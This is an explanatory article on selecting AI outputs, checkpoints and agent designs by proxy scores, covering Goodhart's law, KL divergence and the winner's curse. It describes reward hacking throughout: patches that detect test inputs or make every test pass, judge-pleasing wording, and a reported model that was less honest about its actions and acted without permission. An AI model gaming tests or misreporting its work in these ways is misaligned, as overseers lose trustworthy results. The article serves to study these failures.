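# Selection by outcome scores as a form of optimization of AI agents

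## What it means to choose an AI system by its scores

Selection by outcome scores means producing several versions of an AI system, or of its work, scoring each one and keeping the one with the best score. Developers do this all the time, and users of AI tools now do it too. Discussions of how developers optimize AI systems often leave it out because it requires no change to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A score rarely matches exactly what the chooser wants, so repeatedly keeping the top scorer can favour versions that score better than they should.

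A developer might give a bug report to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. The agent makes 16 separate attempts, each ending with a patch, a proposed change to the code. A set of tests then runs on all 16 patches, and the developer receives the patch that passes the most. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repositories with known bugs and hidden tests for the fixes. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored each repository and wrote the tests used to rank the patches, without access to the hidden ones. When the open-weight model Qwen3-32B made the attempts, picking a patch at random solved 22.6% of the problems, and picking the patch that did best on the written tests solved 33.6%. At least one of the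 16 patches was correct on 51.4% of the problems. Choosing by tests therefore improved the results considerably, but it selected a wrong patch on about 89 problems where a correct one was available.

Each patch here is a *candidate*, one of the options to choose from. Its *proxy score* is the number used to rank it, here its result on the written tests. Its *true quality* is how well it does what the developer wants, which is to fix the bug and leave the code working. True quality can't be measured directly, so experimenters use a better measurement than the proxy score to stand in for it, here the hidden tests.

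Even hidden tests are only an approximate measure of whether a fix is good. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the tests from the original human fix on an agent's code and then had a person judge whether the project could merge the change. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but did badly on a checklist that another agent had written for the repository. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 rated 54% of the checklist's complaints about such patches as substantive, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The figure is rough because a model made the ratings, but it suggests that passing hidden tests is not quite the same as being a good fix.

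An *outcome metric* is a proxy score that measures only the result, not how the agent reached it. The bug-fix experiment deliberately used only outcome metrics, because earlier work had found that an agent's visible reasoning can sway a judge unduly. However, such metrics cannot detect misconduct along the way. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes a model that was less honest than its predecessors about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission, but was better at completing hard tasks, so a score for completed tasks alone would have favoured it.

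A *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores a finished attempt. It may be a test suite or a second model acting as judge. Where no test exists, developers often use a *reward model*, which they train on people's comparisons between outputs to give any new output a numerical rating. OpenAI says it optimizes the preference predicted by a reward model because judging how helpful or accurate an answer is takes careful human checking.

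### Outputs, checkpoints and agent designs

The bug fix is a case of selection among outputs. The simplest form is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Systems differ in who or what makes the choice. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a forum notice, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex can produce several responses to a task and let the user pick one. In the code editor Cursor, a judge model compares the runs of parallel agents once all have finished, recommends one, and explains why. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's system selects without a person. It drafts ten edits, keeps the three that pass the most model-written tests, and hands those to a further automated step.

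The final result depends on whether any candidate is correct and whether the chooser picks it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measures the two separately. Training raised the share of problems on which at least one of eight attempts was correct from 46.7% to 60.7%. On such problems, the agent returned a correct patch 72% of the time before training and 83% after.

Selection also happens among saved models. A training run saves copies of the model's weights at different moments, called *checkpoints*, and the research team must choose which to use. A typical rule, used in *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, is to test the checkpoints periodically on a set of validation tasks and keep the one with the highest success rate. The team applied the same rule to rival methods, so the final comparison could still use an earlier,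 better checkpoint of a method that got worse late in training. Companies face a similar choice among finished models. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a public ranking of AI models, a provider typically ends development with several variants that excel at different tasks, and a clear lead on such a ranking can sway which one it officially releases.

The last place is the *agent design*: the code, prompts, memory and tools around a model, also called a harness or scaffold. Engineers try versions of a design on a set of tasks and keep what works, or they use a program that proposes revisions and accepts those that raise the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports one such revision in a production system. A changed prompt raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system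 had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects, its actual job, did not change. Wahi treats prompt revision as separate from selection, since the new text persists and affects every later output. That distinction is fair, but a loop that keeps or discards each revision by its score is still using selection. Revisions can also change more than wording. Giving an agent access to the file system, for example, might expose an answer key, and Wahi argues that such a change should not be described as a short textual edit.

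### How a training step differs

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model against a score. The model produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The updated model then produces the next outputs. Over many such steps, behaviour that the original model almost never showed can become common.

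Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n outputs without changing the model that produced them, so every request starts from the same model. If that model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some exploit, selection is likely to find it only when somebody draws a great many samples, whereas training may make the exploit routine.

Selection can still achieve a lot. OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that searched the web, beat answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the reason may be that 64 attempts could visit many more websites. The amount of optimization grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of answers to choose from.

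Choosing among checkpoints is a mixed case, because the weights differ between candidates, but training produced those weights and the selection score decides only which set is kept. Sometimes the same score is used for both training and selection. *PragReST* (2026), on teaching models to grasp implied meaning, picked its checkpoint with the same judge that had supplied the training reward, applied to newly generated questions. New questions guard against memorized answers, but, as Wahi points out about arrangements of this kind, they do not help if the judge has a blind spot, since it affects both training and selection.

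### Evaluating with a metric and selecting on it

Developers may describe a metric as "only for evaluation", meaning that no training step uses it. This can be accurate but misleading, because the metric still shapes the system if the team uses it to decide which checkpoint to keep, which change to undo or when to stop training. A workable test is whether the team would have kept something else if the scores had been different. If so, the team was selecting on the metric as well as evaluating with it.

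For this reason, careful researchers use separate sets of tasks for selection and measurement. They compare candidates on a *selection set*, then measure the winner on a *held-out set* that plays no part in training or selection. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares six checkpoints on a development set called Dev-150, chooses the one from step 100, and only then uses a separate set, Final-945, for the reported result. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same principle to outputs, saving eight patches per problem before comparing ways of choosing among them and withholding the hidden test results from every selection method.

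Selection is messier in everyday development. *olmo-eval* (2026), in which the nonprofit AI institute Ai2 announces an evaluation tool, describes developers who rerun their benchmarks after every adjustment to a model's data or architecture to see whether an earlier gain holds up. They decide in each round what to keep, so each round is a small selection, although it probably feels like checking their work. Wahi warns that even aggregate results pass information about a protected test set into the system if they repeatedly influence what a team keeps.

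The metric in a results table may also not be the one used to choose the system. *Turbo Harness* (2026), on optimizing agent harnesses, reports choosing checkpoints for one benchmark by their pass rate on 99 validation issues, after discarding those whose behaviour had lost most of its variety, and states this exclusion as part of the selection rule. *Paritok-4B* (2026), on a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read, reports releasing the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. It also discloses that repeating its published comparison would lead a reader to choose step 2,200. Without that disclosure, a reader could easily have taken the four tests for a final check on a model that had already been chosen.

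### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, starting from a model of selection. In this model, a system can be in many states s, each with a true value G(s) that is hidden from the chooser and a measured value M(s) that the chooser can see. The chooser sets a threshold c and permits only states with M(s) ≥ c. Raising c increases the pressure.

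*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If M = G + noise, a state with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lucky error, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. For example, a patch might come first among 16 because an unreliable test happened to pass. *The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrates the effect with real models. Its researchers entered identical checkpoints in a public ranking and got different scores, so a provider could gain points by entering copies and keeping the higher score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that when noise is the only problem, the top scorer is still the best bet, and the chooser's only mistake is to take its score at face value.

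In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds among ordinary candidates fails among extreme ones. Patches that pass more tests may usually be better, but on a nearly impossible task, the only patch that passes every test may do so by checking for the test inputs and returning the expected answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

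*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, if a developer notices that an agent's successful attempts come with long logs and tells the agent to write long logs, the logs will grow but the fixes won't improve. Writers disagree about whether pure selection can have this effect. *Goodhart Taxonomy* holds that it cannot, because choosing an algorithm by its test results does not change how the algorithm performs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more loosely, for a case in which a reward model has learned to credit length because long answers tend to be informative, and then selects longer answers that are no better. The dispute seems to be mostly about labels. Manheim and Garrabrant would count that failure as a worse case of one of the first two kinds,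 and the 2022 paper predicts that it will look like the regressional kind in experiments.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. An agent that knows which tests will rank its attempts and cares about winning could weaken the tests. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the second party more subtly ties what it wants to the error in the chooser's metric, so that the chooser picks both together. The 2022 paper set this possibility aside because its models were not capable enough for such strategies, and cautioned that the laws it measured might break down once models became capable enough.

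*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high proxy score by exploiting the proxy's flaws without doing what the developer intended. It can be of the adversarial kind, in which the agent aims at the score, or the extremal kind, in which the behaviour arose by accident and was selected for its high score.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this scheme, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because a winner that is a little worse than its score is a much smaller problem than a winner that is worse than an average candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize this difference in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the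 true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

This leaves open whether, for the same gain in proxy score, selection loses as much true quality as training, and whether it does so in the same way. An experiment could settle the first question by starting from one model, one set of tasks and one proxy score, raising that score equally by selection and by training, and then evaluating both results with a measure that neither process had used. Answering the second would also require examining how the resulting systems earned their scores, since two equal losses might come from luck in one case and a learned exploit in the other.

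## How much optimization the best of n candidates applies

An experiment that compares selection with training needs a common measure of how much each one optimizes. Researchers mostly use the KL divergence between the outputs a procedure returns and those of the unchanged model. For each returned output, they take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average the results to get a value in nats. If a chooser discards the lower-scoring half of everything a model might write and returns a random output from the rest, each remaining output becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Keeping only the top 1% gives log 100, or about 4.6 nats. OpenAI gives the general rule that the divergence for such a filter is the negative logarithm of the chance that an ordinary sample falls in the set the chooser keeps.

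### The distribution of the winner

Best-of-n sampling differs slightly from keeping the top 1/n of outputs, because n draws may all turn out mediocre. Its exact distribution follows from ranks alone. Give every possible output a quantile u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. Assume for now that no two outputs tie and that no single output has a noticeable probability. A random draw is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it lands at or below u with probability u. The winner lands at or below u only if all n independent draws do, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n is the density of the winner's quantile:

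f(u) = n·u^(n−1)

With 16 candidates, this density is 16 at the very top and about 0.0005 at the median. Selection therefore makes the best outputs 16 times as likely and almost never returns a below-average one. The density without selection is 1 everywhere, so the ratio in the KL divergence is simply n·u^(n−1). Its average logarithm is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and under the winner's density the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

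KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The first term is the KL divergence that would result from keeping only the top 1/n of the distribution. The second subtracts nearly one nat, because the best of n candidates often falls outside the top 1/n. The best of 16, for example, is in the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time.

A similar argument gives the chance that the winner outscores a fresh draw from the same model. Each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the fresh draw with probability n/(n+1). The table also lists the winner's expected proxy score if scores follow a normal distribution.

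| Candidates (n) | KL divergence, in nats | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw | Expected top score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 4.28 |

Once n is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to match that (though nats are not directly comparable between the two methods). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at 12,500 candidates, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on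 A100 GPUs. At the same rate, 10 nats would take roughly 3,400 hours. Computing requirements alone therefore keep most selection among outputs in the upper rows of the table.

Experimenters can use a single pool of samples to estimate results for many values of n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) draws 256 outputs per prompt and sorts them by proxy score. The output at rank i, counting from the worst, wins a random subset of size n only if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 outputs ranked below it. Its chance of winning is therefore C(i−1, n−1)/C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each output's true quality by this chance and adding up the results gives the winner's expected true quality for any n up to 256.

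### Why the formula is an upper bound

Many papers, including one by Coste and colleagues, treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a score that is higher for 1. The best of n is 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The probability of 1 can at most double, from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

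The derivation above fails here because a range of quantiles corresponds to the same output. Selection still pushes the quantile upward within that range, but this doesn't change what the user receives. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a second proof that makes this explicit. The proof starts from continuous random variables for which the formula is exact and then maps them to outputs. Applying the same map to two distributions can reduce the divergence between them but never increase it.

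The formula overstates the optimization more when the model repeats itself more often. If no two outputs tie in score and none has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a long answer whose most likely wording has a probability of one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer every time, they found that the formula was a loose upper bound even at around 20 samples.

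Ties matter more for coding agents. A coarse score limits how much optimization selection can apply, however varied the patches are. Suppose a quarter of an agent's attempts pass every test and the chooser returns a random passing attempt. Selection can make passing attempts at most four times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats. With 16 attempts the divergence is 1.32 nats, compared with the formula's 1.84, and further attempts add almost nothing.

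Plots that used the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves the output distribution, so best-of-n performs at least as well per nat as they suggested. It also compares well with rerunning a model until the score passes a threshold. If one output in 16 passes, rerunning takes 16 draws on average and moves the distribution by log 16, or 2.77 nats, nearly a nat more than best-of-16 does. The accepted output beats a fresh draw 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the best of 16. Beirami and colleagues conclude that rerunning gives more reward for the same amount of computation, while best-of-n gives a better result for the same divergence.

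### What the pressure buys in score

The last column of the table comes from the same density. If scores follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected score is the average of x weighted by n·Φ(x)^(n−1)·φ(x), where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the share of draws below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) generalizes this integral to every rank. The values for 4 and 16 candidates come from a University of Washington table. The values for larger n come from the approximation (0.2069·log(log n) + 0.942)^4, which *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives for samples of up to 100 million.

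The gains from adding candidates shrink quickly. Going from one candidate to four raises the expected score by 1.03 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 raises it by about the same amount. The share of normal draws above x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the best of n tends to be near the point where that share is 1/n. Solving for x gives √(2 log n), which is a rough upper bound on the expected score. It gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the true figure is 1.03, and 4.29 for 10,000, where a simulation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 3.85. The formula still has the right growth pattern, and the divergence is close to log n nats, so the score rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

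No other method can do much better with the same divergence. Mroueh proves that if scores have standard deviation σ under the original model and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most σ·√(2K). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, and minimizing this sum over t gives the square-root bound. For the best of 16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations and the expected gain is 1.77. For every n in the table, best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the maximum gain the bound allows.

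Whether the gain is real depends on the errors in the score. Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on true quality when a reward model learns from M comparisons between outputs: beyond roughly log M nats, more optimization can raise only the proxy score. (The exact limit also depends on how many of those comparisons are relevant to a given prompt.)

The figures in the table assume that scores are normally distributed. On a suite of 20 tests, a candidate can't pass more than 20, so with enough attempts the top score stops rising. But if a reward model occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake, the top score can far exceed the figures in the table.

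### Small divergence and rare flaws

Divergence is an average, so it can be only a few nats even when something rare becomes much more common. If each output has a 0.001 chance of containing some flaw, the chance that at least one of n outputs contains it is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 1.6% for 16 outputs, 6.2% for 64 and 63% for 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version, 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), for a model that answers many queries with different chances of failure.

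If a flaw lowers an output's score, selecting from more candidates makes it rarer. If the flaw earns the top score, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears, so with 1,000 candidates, a flaw that occurs in one output in a thousand is returned more often than not. The KL divergence with 1,000 candidates is at most 5.9 nats, less than the 10 nats that OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached before quality fell.

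Measuring the divergence at a smaller n may not reveal that it will rise at a larger one. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five possible outputs, where the highest-scoring one has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence soon levels off near 1.4 nats, once the chooser reliably finds the second-best output. It climbs again as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to turn up regularly. If that output is an exploit, a developer who measured the divergence at 100 candidates would have concluded that increasing n had stopped changing the output distribution.

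Inspecting ordinary outputs has a similar weakness. A developer who reads 100 of them has a 90% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-thousand flaw. Jones and colleagues try to address this by estimating each query's probability of producing a bad output, even when no bad output has appeared, and extrapolating from the largest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This could help with selection too, but only for a behaviour that somebody already knows to look for, so an unknown way of fooling the score is harder to forecast.

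Methods that produce the same divergence from the original model, measured in nats, can also carry very different risks. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a model that behaves normally except that, in a fraction α of cases, it produces one particular output whose original probability was q. Its divergence is about α·log(α/q). Raising a one-in-a-million output to 1% of all cases therefore produces a divergence of less than 0.1 nats, while choosing the better of two candidates produces 0.19. Yet choosing the better of two can at most double the frequency of any output, so the one-in-a-million output stays at two in a million or less. Because best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely, the number of candidates is a better guide to rare flaws than the divergence.

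Low divergence from the original model protects against outputs that are rare enough under that model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would overrate, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the original model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats, and no feasible number of samples would produce it by chance. The exploits to worry about in selection are therefore those that a model already produces once in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

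Wahi gives a small example in which a larger shift in a model's output distribution is safer than a smaller one. The model has three equally likely outputs of equal true quality, and the proxy overrates the second. Shifting probability towards the first output by 0.28 nats reduces the average error in the score, while shifting it towards the second by only 0.013 nats increases the error. Knowing how far a distribution has moved is therefore of little use without also knowing where the score is wrong.

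### One choice for all tasks, or a new choice for each

Choosing one of m checkpoints has a separate limit, because a random pick would have produced the same choice with probability 1/m. No pattern of behaviour, even across every task the model will ever do, can become more than m times as likely as under a random pick, so the total divergence from a random pick is at most log m nats. For 20 checkpoints, that is 3.0 nats, slightly more information than four yes-or-no answers contain.

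Best-of-n selects separately on every task. Choosing the best of 16 candidates applies up to 1.84 nats of optimization per task, and the divergences add up across independent tasks, so the total for 1,000 tasks can reach 1,835 nats. This is about 600 times the maximum for a single choice among 20 checkpoints. Best-of-n can pick a lucky patch for one bug and an unrelated lucky patch for the next, while a team choosing a checkpoint has to accept everything that checkpoint does.

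The choice of checkpoint may use even less than log m. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studies an analyst who looks at m results and reports one. It defines information usage as a measure of how much the choice depends on noise in the data. If all m results are equally good and the analyst reports the highest, the choice depends on noise alone and uses the full log m nats. If one result is clearly better than the others, the analyst would pick it again on new data, and the choice uses very little. Adding randomness to the choice also reduces information usage. For example, picking at random from the top 5 of 20 equally good checkpoints uses log 4, or 1.39 nats. Measuring the winner on a held-out set brings the usage to zero for the reported result.

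Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints does little to select for luck on individual tasks, because log 20, or 3.0 nats, cannot encode the right lucky guess for each of 1,000 problems. But it is enough to select a checkpoint that already has a general habit of gaming the tests. If one of the 20 has learned to recognize test inputs and return the expected answers, it may well have the highest score. The team that picks it then gets that behaviour on every task where it works, without any further selection. By contrast, a model without this habit that finds such a trick once in 1,000 attempts would return it on at most 1.6% of tasks under best-of-16, even though best-of-16 applies far more optimization in total across the tasks.

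The log m figure also leaves out training, which may already have moved every checkpoint a long way from the original model. By the formula for rare flaws, if each of 20 checkpoints had an independent 5% chance of having learned to game the tests, at least one would have done so 64% of the time. Checkpoints from a single run share much of their training, so their chances are probably far from independent. A team that compares several separate runs may come closer to the 64%.

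## Why the winner's score overstates its quality

With regressional Goodhart, the winner tends to be worse than its score because luck helped it win. A simple model, in which the score is the sum of two independent parts, gives the size of the shortfall:

score = quality + error

The error might come from an unreliable test, or from a reward model that gives certain phrasing a higher score regardless of quality. Suppose for now that quality and error both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The chooser sees only the score, which is the sum of the two, and must estimate how much of it is quality.

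### How much of a high score to believe

Let b be the share of the score to credit to quality. The right b leaves a remainder, quality − b·score, that has no correlation with the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of quality and score is Var(quality), while the variance of the score is Var(quality) + Var(error). The remainder's covariance with the score is therefore zero when

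b = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Uncorrelated normal quantities are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is therefore b·s. (If the average score is not zero, b applies to the distance from the average.) Since the chooser looks only at scores, b also applies to the winner, however many candidates it beat.

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, then b is one half and the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above average, so the winner has a score of 2.5 and a quality of 1.25. The best of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a quality of 2.3. The gap between score and quality is larger with 1,000 draws, at 2.3 instead of 1.25, but the winner is still much better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the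 same factor and points out that if this is the only kind of error, true quality must keep rising with the proxy score.

This shortfall is the *winner's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and all of that is error.

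The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation of error apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00. The chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98% over the same range.

Overstating the winner's quality is a different problem from picking the wrong winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, calls the loss from a wrong pick regret and argues that the right correction depends on which problem the decision-maker cares about. With 16 candidates in the model above, the best candidate's quality averages 1.77 and the winner's averages 1.25, so the average regret is 0.52. The winner's score overstates its quality by an average of 1.25, more than twice the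 regret.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the chooser would have expected before measuring. In simulations for *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), estimates shrunk this way stayed unbiased after selection, whatever the selection threshold, provided the prior expectation was correct. If all scores are equally reliable, shrinking corrects the winner's expected quality but doesn't change the order of the candidates. If reliability varies, it can change which candidate is chosen. A score of 2.0 with b = 0.5 implies an expected quality of 1.0, while a score of 1.6 with b = 0.8 implies 1.28, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

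Animal breeders have long used this factor, which they call heritability, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to language models that rewrite their own instructions.

Measuring the winner again helps only if the error changes. A test that fails at random may give a different result on a second run, but a reward model will usually give the same output the same score, including any error. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that using one predictive model to choose a policy and another, trained on different data, to evaluate it can still produce large false gains, because the two models can share a bias. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy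 could beat random assignment, and the usual model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. Estimating the winner's true quality therefore requires a measurement with different weaknesses, such as a person's review of a patch that was selected by its test results.

### A rare flaw that makes quality fall

If scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, but selecting from more agents doesn't lower the winner's quality on average. More selection makes the winner worse only if, above some point, higher scores indicate lower quality. A single rare flaw can cause this if it raises an agent's score while lowering its quality.

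Keep the same model, but suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a higher score than any normal output and makes it worth −3. A coding agent might, for instance, occasionally write a patch that makes every test report success. Since best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever one appears, the expected quality is

0.999^n · (quality of an ordinary winner) − 3 · (1 − 0.999^n)

| Candidates (n) | Chance that a flawed output wins | Expected quality without the flaw | Expected quality with the flaw |
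|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The winner's proxy score keeps rising as candidates are added, but its expected quality peaks near 60 candidates. If no flaw has appeared by then, one more candidate improves an ordinary winner by about 0.0045 on average. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing a winner of quality 1.64 with one of quality −3, an expected loss of about 0.0046. Beyond roughly 540 candidates, choosing by score is worse than choosing at random.

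The usual checks on a scoring method would show almost no sign of the flaw. The flaw lowers the average quality of the model's outputs by only 0.003. If a developer compares random pairs of outputs, the better one scores higher 75% of the time without the flaw and 74.85% of the time with it.

### Quality at each rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general account of when best-of-n declines. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the quality of outputs that outscore 99% of the model's work. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so its expected quality is

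V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

In the model with normal errors, Q rises over the whole range of u. With the rare flaw, Q rises until u = 0.999 and then drops to −3.

Best-of-n can decline only if Q turns down somewhere. An extra candidate changes the result only by outscoring the current winner, which moves the chosen output to a higher quantile. If Q never falls, that move cannot reduce expected quality. Gui and colleagues write the gain from one more candidate as

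V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n·(1−u) dQ(u)

Here u^n is the chance that the first n candidates all fall below quantile u, and 1−u is the chance that the next one falls above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n+1). The effect of going from 16 to 17 candidates therefore depends mostly on how Q changes around the 94th percentile, while the effect of going from 1,000 to 1,001 depends mostly on how it changes around the 99.9th.

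Gui and colleagues also prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, V has a single peak, and a chooser who knew the curve exactly could stop at the first candidate that brought no gain. But real estimates are noisy, and if easy tasks peak early and hard ones late, the average curve for a mixture of them may turn more than once.

Since the formula uses only ranks, best-of-n gives the same result under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order. In training, rescaling can matter. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents the failure they call catastrophic Goodhart, which arises when a trained model earns enormous scores on a few outputs. Compressing the scores into a bounded range without changing their order gives best-of-n no such protection, because the same candidate still wins.

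Treating the top scores as ties does change the result. In the rare-flaw example, a chooser could pick at random among all outputs above the 99th percentile. Flawed outputs make up a tenth of that group, so the chance of picking one would never exceed 10%. Even with unlimited candidates, expected quality would settle near 1.4, slightly above the peak of ordinary best-of-n. However, the chooser would have to set the cut-off without knowing how common the flaw was.

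### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Whether Q starts to fall can depend on how often the score contains very large errors. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are correct and worth 1, half are wrong and worth 0, and the score is this value plus an independent error. An attempt that scores 10 is either correct with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. The more common an error of 9 is relative to an error of 10, the more likely the attempt is to be correct.

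With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the attempt is almost certainly correct. Laplace errors become rarer by a constant factor with each extra unit. With a scale of 1, that factor is e (about 2.7), so the odds that the attempt is correct are about 2.7 to 1 at this score and at any higher one. The probability of heavy-tailed errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as an error of 100.

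| Distribution of errors | Correct at score 3 | Correct at score 10 | Correct at score 100 | Best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 99.99% | nearly 100% | keeps improving |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | levels off at 73% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% | rises, then returns to 50% |

Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for any true quality with an upper and lower limit, as long as the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches the best possible value, but slowly, because the share of wrong winners shrinks more slowly than any power of n. With Laplace errors, it approaches a level between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of a random pick. In the example with half the attempts correct, they calculate that the best number of candidates is 5 for one degree of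 freedom, 11 for three, and between 22 and 24 for five, where the tails are lighter.

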